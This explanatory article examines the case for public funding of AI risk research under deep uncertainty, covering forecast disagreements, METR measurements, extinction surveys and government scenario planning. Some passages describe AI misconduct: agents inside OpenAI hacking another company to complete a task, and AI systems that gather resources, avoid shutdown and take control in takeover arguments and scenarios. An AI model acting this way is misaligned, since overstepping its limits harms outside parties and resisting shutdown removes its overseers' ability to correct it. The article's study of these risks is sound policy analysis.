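# Public Funding of AI Risk Research Under Deep Uncertainty

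## What is the argument for public funding of AI risk research?

Public funding of AI risk research is government spending on studies of what artificial intelligence systems can do, how they fail, how people misuse them and what protects against harm. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will turn out benign, disruptive or catastrophic, and they have no agreed method for settling the question. Supporters of public funding therefore argue that governments should pay for research to narrow the disagreement and, in the meantime, prepare for more than one outcome.

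Yoshua Bengio made the case for public funding before a Canadian House of Commons committee on 26 September 2024. Bengio is a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. The committee was studying disinformation (House of Commons of Canada, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2024), but Matthew Green, a New Democrat MP, asked him whether talk of a technological singularity (a point after which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible) was overstated. Bengio replied that nobody can predict the future, that AI researchers disagree, and that some scenarios are fantastically good and others terrible. He said public policy has a responsibility "to invest, to make sure we see through this fog better" and to avoid the catastrophic cases (House of Commons of Canada, transcript, 2024). A few minutes earlier, he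 had explained that this falls to governments because companies compete to sell things and maximise profit, which he called perfectly normal, and so are not working for the collective good.

*AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024) reports that he used the same image at a Montreal conference that year. He said AI developers are driving on a mountain road in fog, perhaps towards a precipice, without enough scientific evidence to know whether they are.

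Bengio's answer to Green gives public funding two purposes, to understand the risks and to protect against catastrophe, and a government could fund one while neglecting the other. He had treated them separately in earlier testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked for binding regulation with independent audits, a large increase in open research on AI safety and governance, and immediate work on countermeasures against "rogue" AI systems and people who use AI to do harm. He wanted investment on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technology. The following month, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US government advisory committee that the countermeasure research should be classified and carried out by independent non-profit laboratories, funded mostly by governments.

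Bengio wants AI regulation as well as publicly funded research. In London in November 2025, he called state investment in research on AI risks humanity's most important project, and also called for transparency rules (Hersey, 2025). On another occasion, CKOM reported, he told Canadian MPs to pass an AI law at once, even if it was imperfect. He wants both because the possible harm is so large. He conceded to senators that the most extreme risks are very uncertain, but said their magnitude made him lean towards prudence.

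### The six premises

Bengio was answering an MP with a minute or two left on the clock, and he left several steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The possible outcomes of advanced AI differ enormously. If every plausible future were about equally good, nobody would need to know which was coming. The distance between existing forecasts tests this premise.
2. Nobody can say with authority which outcome is coming. Here the test is why forecasters differ, because a disagreement that came down to a plain mistake would not need a research programme to clear it up.
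3. Research can narrow the range. One test is what publicly funded research on AI risk has found so far. Another is whether public research has settled uncertainty of this kind before.
4. The new knowledge would change decisions. A government that would adopt the same policy whatever the researchers found has no practical use for their findings, so the question is what it is worth to learn more before deciding.
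5. Private funders will supply too little of the research. This depends on why the public should pay and not the AI companies. How much governments should spend, and how much they do spend, then determines whether public money fills the gap.
6. Until the knowledge arrives, policy has to suit several futures. That raises the question of how a government can choose a policy without relying on one forecast, and also whether it should wait for the evidence before it regulates.

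Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can accept all six premises, because none of them requires catastrophe to be likely. The people who will reject the argument early are those who are confident of either outcome. A sceptic who is sure that AI will be harmless sees no uncertainty worth paying to reduce, and a pessimist who is sure of disaster may see a research programme as a way of putting off the decision.

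Someone could also accept the first four premises and still want the AI companies to pay. The case for *public* money depends on the claim about private funders, and Bengio's remark about profit only begins to defend that claim. *Preparing for Launch*, by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives some of the reasoning. It argues that leading AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but that in the worst case this incentive could be tiny compared with the risks to everybody else. It estimates that technical research on misuse and misalignment accounts for around 2% of published AI papers and roughly $100 million a year. Those figures, from 2025, show that the field was small, but they do not by themselves show that it was too small or that private incentives were the cause.

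### Risk and deep uncertainty

The second premise depends on a distinction that economists have used for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight complained that people use the word "risk" for both what they can measure and what they cannot. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the other "uncertainty". Knight used the distinction to explain profit. Businesses can plan around a known chance, so he thought that only uncertainty could explain why some of them earn more than their costs.

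Risk is a situation in which people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities from data or a trusted model. A car insurer, for example, doesn't know whether a particular driver will crash next year, but it can set a price using records of many similar drivers.

The harder case is now called deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined it in a 2003 study for RAND, a US policy research institute, as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how things work, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. An eighteen-year-old choosing a trade for a forty-year working life faces something like this. No table gives the odds that a given occupation will still exist in 2060, the parents and the careers adviser disagree about where the economy is going, and the family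 may not even agree on what a good working life is.

The definition of deep uncertainty in the university course notes CEVE 421/521 includes cases where the list of outcomes is incomplete. The notes give AI's long-term impact on society and the economy as an example, in contrast to storm surges on a coast with very long records. A later textbook definition, which appears in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty*, adds disagreement about where the system's boundaries lie. This matters for AI because some researchers think the thing to study is the model, while others think it is the society that uses the model.

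Many risk analysts see no need for a separate category of deep uncertainty, according to Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty*. They think subjective probability (a number expressing someone's considered degree of belief) is enough, provided the analyst checks how much the answer depends on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, disagree in the case of AI in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say a grounded probability comes from either a reference class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and forecasters' personal estimates often vary by orders of magnitude.

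A simple calculation shows why that spread is a problem. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would certainly avert a loss of 100. If the loss has probability *p*, the expected benefit is 100*p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1 in 100. A forecaster who believes *p* is 1 in 10 expects a benefit of ten times the cost, while one who believes it is 1 in 1,000 expects to lose nine-tenths of the money. Both calculations are correct, and the forecasters disagree only about *p*.

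Defenders of subjective probability can fairly reply that a government refusing the policy is acting as if *p* were below 1 in 100, whether or not anyone writes the number down. But this disagreement about method barely weakens the case for research. If the right decision changes within the range of estimates that informed people hold, both sides have a reason to want better information.

### What AI risk science includes

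The research in question covers several kinds of work, and they answer different questions. Call the whole of it AI risk science.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Bengio described one to the Canadian committee, in which researchers in Switzerland found that GPT-4 was better than humans at changing people's minds in writing, especially when it had access to the person's Facebook page. Testing also has to continue once systems are in use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its predictions partly relied on diagnoses that humans had already made.

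Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Bengio explained the difficulty to the Senate by comparing it to writing a contract. Nobody can write down every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor found that studies of AI misuse and data on AI incidents are both badly underdeveloped. They saw a striking lack of knowledge about how criminals, terrorists and hostile states use AI. They also pointed out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, draws its cases from news reports, so it omits harms that no journalist noticed.

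The case for public funding also covers research on economic effects, because governments may have to handle harms such as job losses and wider inequality. How they prepare can depend heavily on which measure of AI use they rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A labour ministry that saw only the first figure would prepare for much faster change than one that saw the second.

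### Opposed expectations, similar advice

Bengio thought in 2023 that human-level AI could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades, and that loss of human control was a real possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations mostly stay in control. They also consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. But they still treat reducing uncertainty as a "first-rate policy goal" and want more public funding for research on AI risks, which they think would help whichever view turns out to be right.

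Besides grants, they want governments to weigh every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. For example, openly released models are easier for outside researchers to study, while keeping models on a company's servers may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

Fist and colleagues expect more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They think the next decade of AI will reshape the economy, science and national power if current trends continue. They advise governments to "adapt to uncertainty while working to reduce it", and they support this with the example of the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1955 essay, he foresaw both the automation that semiconductors would bring and the danger of climate change, but he also predicted cheap nuclear energy, which never came. If he could not tell which of his predictions would prove right, a government should not expect to do better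 by picking the right expert.

They first want better measurement, so that officials know when to act. They think it would be far too expensive today to prove mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure, but that improving AI could suddenly make it affordable. A government that tracks AI's ability to do this can wait until then and fix its slow procurement rules in the meantime.

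This agreement warrants some caution because all of these people work in research or research policy and have little to lose by recommending more research. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor have no stake in making AI look dangerous, so their support is decent evidence that a person can want this research without accepting the catastrophic forecasts.

Some specialists think research cannot remove deep uncertainty. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, treats "deep" and "irreducible" uncertainty as the same thing, and attributes it to the limits of prediction in complex systems, the different perspectives of the people involved, and the way such systems keep changing. Fist and colleagues partly agree, saying that nobody could have foreseen that chips for video games would end up training AI models. But they think better testing can reduce many uncertainties about what AI systems can do and what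 effects they have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect worldviews to keep clashing whatever the evidence shows, but still want the evidence. The premise that research can reduce uncertainty therefore looks much safer for specific questions, such as whether a given model can help an amateur attack a power grid, than for the broad question of whether AI will go well.

### Where they would spend the money

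Bengio, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Fist and colleagues all recommend funding research, but they disagree about what to fund. Bengio proposes laboratories that would work in secret, under multilateral oversight, on countermeasures to AI systems that escape human control. These laboratories would provide protection more than knowledge, and they would be most valuable if his worst scenarios are real possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety research already concentrates too much on harmful capabilities. They would fund studies of how people use and misuse AI, syntheses of existing evidence, and adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Fist and colleagues want early-warning systems and defensive technology because they assume dangerous capabilities will spread quickly. They also want faster AI-driven science, because stalled progress leads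 to deaths too.

Proposals for dealing with biological weapons show the contrast. Bengio warned the Senate that AI could let many more people design a pathogen, and wanted limits on who can use the most powerful systems. Fist and colleagues want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and want faster work on vaccines and on ultraviolet light that kills airborne viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the danger is real but say it is not specific to AI, because so much information is already online. They would focus on defences that already work against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials.

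Experiments could test part of this dispute. Policymakers and advisory bodies have asked researchers for evidence of "marginal risk", meaning the danger a technology adds to what is already available, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of the request. A study could give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If the AI group did much better, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the internet. A negligible difference would weaken Bengio's case for restricting access, at least for the models tested.

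## How far apart are the forecasts, and why?

The argument for public research begins with the premise that the plausible outcomes of advanced AI differ enormously. Published forecasts differ by decades on timing and by a factor of a hundred or more on the odds of catastrophe. But some of these differences exist only because forecasters were answering different questions.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes the two ends of the range. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity.) At one end, machines do all the work and the economy grows by roughly 20–30% a year. At the other, AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones take control and humanity dies out. Many economists expect neither. The paper also lists published forecasts for the arrival of "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better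 than people. These range from 2027 to 2047.

### When would it arrive?

Three groups published new forecasts in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in 2025 and has revised its dates several times since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest revision. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the spring results. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the fourth round. The table also includes the forecasting website Metaculus, using the figure that Growiec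 and Prettner quote.

| Forecasters and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| The same | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
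| Metaculus, April 2026 (Growiec and Prettner) | "Transformative AI", in the economists' wording | Median 2032 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same panel | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
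| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation can be automated | Even odds by 2098 |

The biggest gap in the table is inside a single survey, whose dates for "every task" and "every occupation" are 56 years apart. That is more than twice the distance between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why they aren't. Differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap. A government official who quoted one of these dates without saying which question it answered could be off by half a century.

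Survey answers also change quickly. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. The newest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

Individual forecasters are unsure as well. The expert panel's median forecast gives a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065, provided it happens this century. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. So even if the experts agreed on a central estimate, much of the uncertainty would remain.

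### How fast are the systems improving?

Many of the shorter forecasts extrapolate from measured progress, and the best-known measure comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary tests go out of date because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the next test aren't comparable. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from jobs that take a few seconds to research problems for which experts get about eight hours, and rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for an hour or do half of a person's job.

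In 2026 the models also reached the limit of what this measure could capture. When the expert panel began answering questions on 20 April, the longest horizon at a stricter 80% success rate was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the 50% success rate, the same model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

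By then, the AI Futures Project had found other problems with the measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Researchers also disagree about how steeply the trend should bend upwards. The group now gives more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

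Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, guessed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and set an uplift of 20 as the threshold for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. Starting from 1.04 takes nearly nine doublings and gives spring 2030.

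Forecasters still rely on judgement where their models leave gaps. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland use the same model but reach different dates. In an earlier AI Futures Project post, Lifland attributed this partly to "a pure vibes-level difference".

In November 2026 METR published a different kind of evidence, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by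 November was below 4%. They call the METR report the biggest single reason for moving to 2027.

The report is good evidence that progress at one company has accelerated, but much weaker evidence for forecasts of a particular month in 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But it also thought further automation of research could speed up progress more.

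### How quickly would the economy change?

Someone could accept all of this and still expect the economy to change slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate odds for the technology and for its spread. He thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the time between that point and AI actually doing half of such jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Two people who agree on 2034 could therefore disagree about whether a labour ministry has until 2037 or well into the 2040s to prepare.

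Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectation of decades partly on the history of electricity. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradual improvement because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so METR's November report has little bearing on it.

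Most economists seem closer to their view. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. This doesn't directly contradict Growiec and Prettner's 20–30% figure, because that figure assumes machines can already do all essential work.

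Most forecasters have so far underestimated AI's capabilities but not its economic effects. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated capability the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* did well, with actual progress at 70–90% of the pace it described. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

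Todd's comparison probably makes forecasters look somewhat less accurate than they were. A forecast for the end of 2026 already counts as a miss in October if the actual result has exceeded it, but a forecast that is too high can't be counted as a miss until the year ends. The misses on mathematics are too large to be explained by this alone. They are a reason to distrust the slower capability dates in the table, but they do little to weaken the slow-adoption view.

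### How likely is catastrophe?

AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean answer in the latest survey was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. Portfolio reports that the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, got responses from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of those responses. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

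Some estimates near 10% are much more alarming because they refer to human extinction from AI within the next decade. The general AI Impacts question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate." He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

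People can worry about extinction from AI and still expect benefits from it. In the spring 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

### What happened when forecasters tried to persuade each other

Discussion did not close the gap, which suggests that it did not come from some people not having heard the other side's arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risks (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The participants exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the scoring for such questions rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

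The AI experts ended with a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them were at or below 1%. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives these figures and quotes the organisers' conclusion that few minds had changed.

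The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. Over eight weeks, 22 people looked for the "cruxes" between them, the questions whose answers by 2030 would shift their views most. Neither side moved much towards the other. The worried participants, all specialists, ended at a median of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended at 0.12%.

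One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Resolving it was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point. The two groups were much closer on the risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included a collapse in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics put that risk at 30% and the worried group at 40%. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would cause harm and how severe it would be. The rest came from general views about how the world works that have little to do with AI.

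The institute has since checked some of the 2022 forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The checks haven't shown whose extinction estimates to trust, because forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to how worried they were about extinction.

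### Would people keep control?

Whether AI would be catastrophic depends on more than its capability and speed. Growiec and Prettner expect people to lose control of AI for two reasons. Competition would push companies to hand decisions to faster machines, even if each company would rather keep a person in charge. An AI system pursuing almost any open-ended goal would also do better by protecting itself and gathering resources, so it might come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. They add that developers would have to get alignment right the first time, since they could not correct a system that had taken over.

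Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. An incident in the summer of 2026 gave the worried side some support. The Los Angeles Times describes how a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company to solve a problem. The incident shows that agents will sometimes cross serious boundaries to complete a task. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep control of anything once people were trying to stop them.

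Forecasters also make different assumptions about how people will respond to AI. Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down, though they call for a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive also called for one and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. An estimate of catastrophe therefore means little unless the forecaster says which response it assumes. A reader's comment under the Normal Tech essay compares AI with asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the danger assuming nobody tries to deflect an asteroid, and then work out what deflection is worth. AI has no such baseline, because making a system controllable is part of making it a useful product.

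### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on extinction estimates at all. They argue that AI risk has neither a reference class nor a trusted model behind it, unlike asteroid risk. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then indicate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No similar reasoning connects current AI to human extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low number, but only for today's systems, not the ones people fear.

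Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good track record could not make up for the missing evidence. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

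The number is so large partly because F and G judge different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both judged the same events, much of the luck would cancel out. On otherwise similar assumptions, roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of rare dangers is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. But a forecaster who judges the odds of rare floods well may still judge AI badly, whatever scoring rule is used.

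Their other objection is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and "several experts feel it is about 10%" is a poor justification, especially if AI researchers and forecasters enter the field because they believe AI is dangerous or world-changing.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus and so has an interest in forecasting, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A government that declines to act is already relying on some estimate, and stating it as a number at least lets other people see and dispute it. Hickman also argues that numerical forecasts make it possible to track who is consistently right about AI progress, and can be used alongside scenarios.

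Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They think forecasts of economic effects and meaningful milestones are worth making because forecasters can build a track record on them. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. Better-chosen milestones would help a government see how fast AI is improving and spreading, but the 2023 collaboration suggests they may do far less to settle the argument about extinction.

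Another reader noticed that the essay itself claims quite confidently that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction. If nobody can estimate that danger, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would increase it. The essay recommends policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. The reader agreed, and asked that the policies also do some good if the danger is high.

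## How can a government choose a policy without relying on one forecast?

A government can ask in which futures each policy would work and in which it would fail, without first deciding which forecaster is right. Planners usually do this with scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of plausible futures, meant for testing plans rather than as predictions. They look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many scenarios even if it is the best in none.

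*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government on science, wrote the scenarios with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a public body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and funds research on their risks. The Government Office for Science wants every department to plan from the same five scenarios.

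### Five futures for 2030

The office began with six "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly shape AI's future but that nobody can yet predict. They are AI's capability; its distribution among companies, countries and users; its security; its adoption; the number of workers it displaces; and cooperation between countries. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. A high security score means AI systems mostly do what people intend and are harder for criminals to exploit.

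| Scenario | AI's ability | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | The same | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | The same | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
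| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The second column gives three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. Even a government that knew how capable AI would be in 2030 would not know which scenario to plan for. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the two scenarios have little else in common. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly the whole market, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs.

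Slow progress isn't necessarily safe either. In Open Frontier, a scenario with the lowest possible capability score, companies publish models nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals use them to automate cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

The Government Office for Science left UK government action out of all five futures so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. This makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast would be. In its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the office admitted that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

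### How the office chose five

The office did most of the narrowing in 2023, when it prepared that earlier set for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It used five uncertainties then, with two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team compared the outcomes in pairs and removed any combination containing two that could not plausibly occur together. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the work.

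For the 2026 set, the office made job displacement a separate uncertainty, because wide use of AI and heavy job losses need not go together. It kept most of the themes but rewrote every scenario. Six uncertainties on a five-point scale allow 15,625 combinations of scores, so any set of five scenarios depends heavily on the judgement of whoever chooses it. The scores are also approximate, and the office gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the main text but a 2 in an annex.

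The Government Office for Science also declined to say how likely each scenario is because, it says, more data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty the way they can resolve risk. This claim is too strong, and if it were true, it would undermine the case for publicly funded research. The Office itself asks officials to work out what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving towards, which would be pointless if no data could reduce the uncertainty. A better reason for leaving out likelihoods is that a department might pick the most likely scenario and plan only for that.

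Scenarios without stated probabilities still depend on judgements about probability, but these are harder to see because they are made when the scenarios are chosen. The 2023 set included "AI Disappoints", in which capabilities improved only somewhat after the early 2020s. The office replaced it with "Slow Burn" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest capability score in the new set means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The office has in effect judged a stall too improbable to plan for. That is reasonable given forecasters' record of underestimating AI's capabilities, but a department that uses only these five scenarios will not find out how a stall would affect its plans.

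In 2023 the office also left out any mostly favourable future, because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require government action. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. It cut the capability score of the scenario now called Open Frontier from 3 to 1, and the safety score of the one now called Take-Off from 4 to 1. An official who stress-tested a policy against both sets might get different answers, partly because the world had changed and partly because the office had made different choices.

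Some forecasters would attach probabilities to the scenarios. Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* promotes an article proposing that policymakers combine a range of scenarios with regular updates on which are becoming more likely. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the idea. Still, people who see five scenarios without probabilities may treat them as equally likely, which would give Take-Off a 20% chance, a figure nobody has defended.

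### The OECD and Canadian scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, presents four scenarios. Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that these range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and that Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. They mainly cover how fast AI improves, while the UK's scenarios also cover who controls AI and what happens to jobs.

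On 26 March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives attended a one-day workshop on national security held by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop's five scenarios. The organisers built them from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier.

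The workshop's first scenario is a stall, in which AI barely improves by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this is unlikely, but include it to mark one end of the range. They add that AI's spread through the economy would transform society even if AI stopped improving in 2026. In the second scenario, users can mostly control advanced AI, but it leaves society vulnerable. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several rivals, by one actor, or by nobody. The organisers deliberately favoured extreme outcomes to draw attention to neglected security risks.

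Cass-Beggs and da Mota also match responses to scenarios. For a stall in AI progress, they suggest promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences, and for uncontrollable superintelligence, international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it. This helps officials think about each danger, but it doesn't tell them what to do now, because they have to act before they know which scenario they are in.

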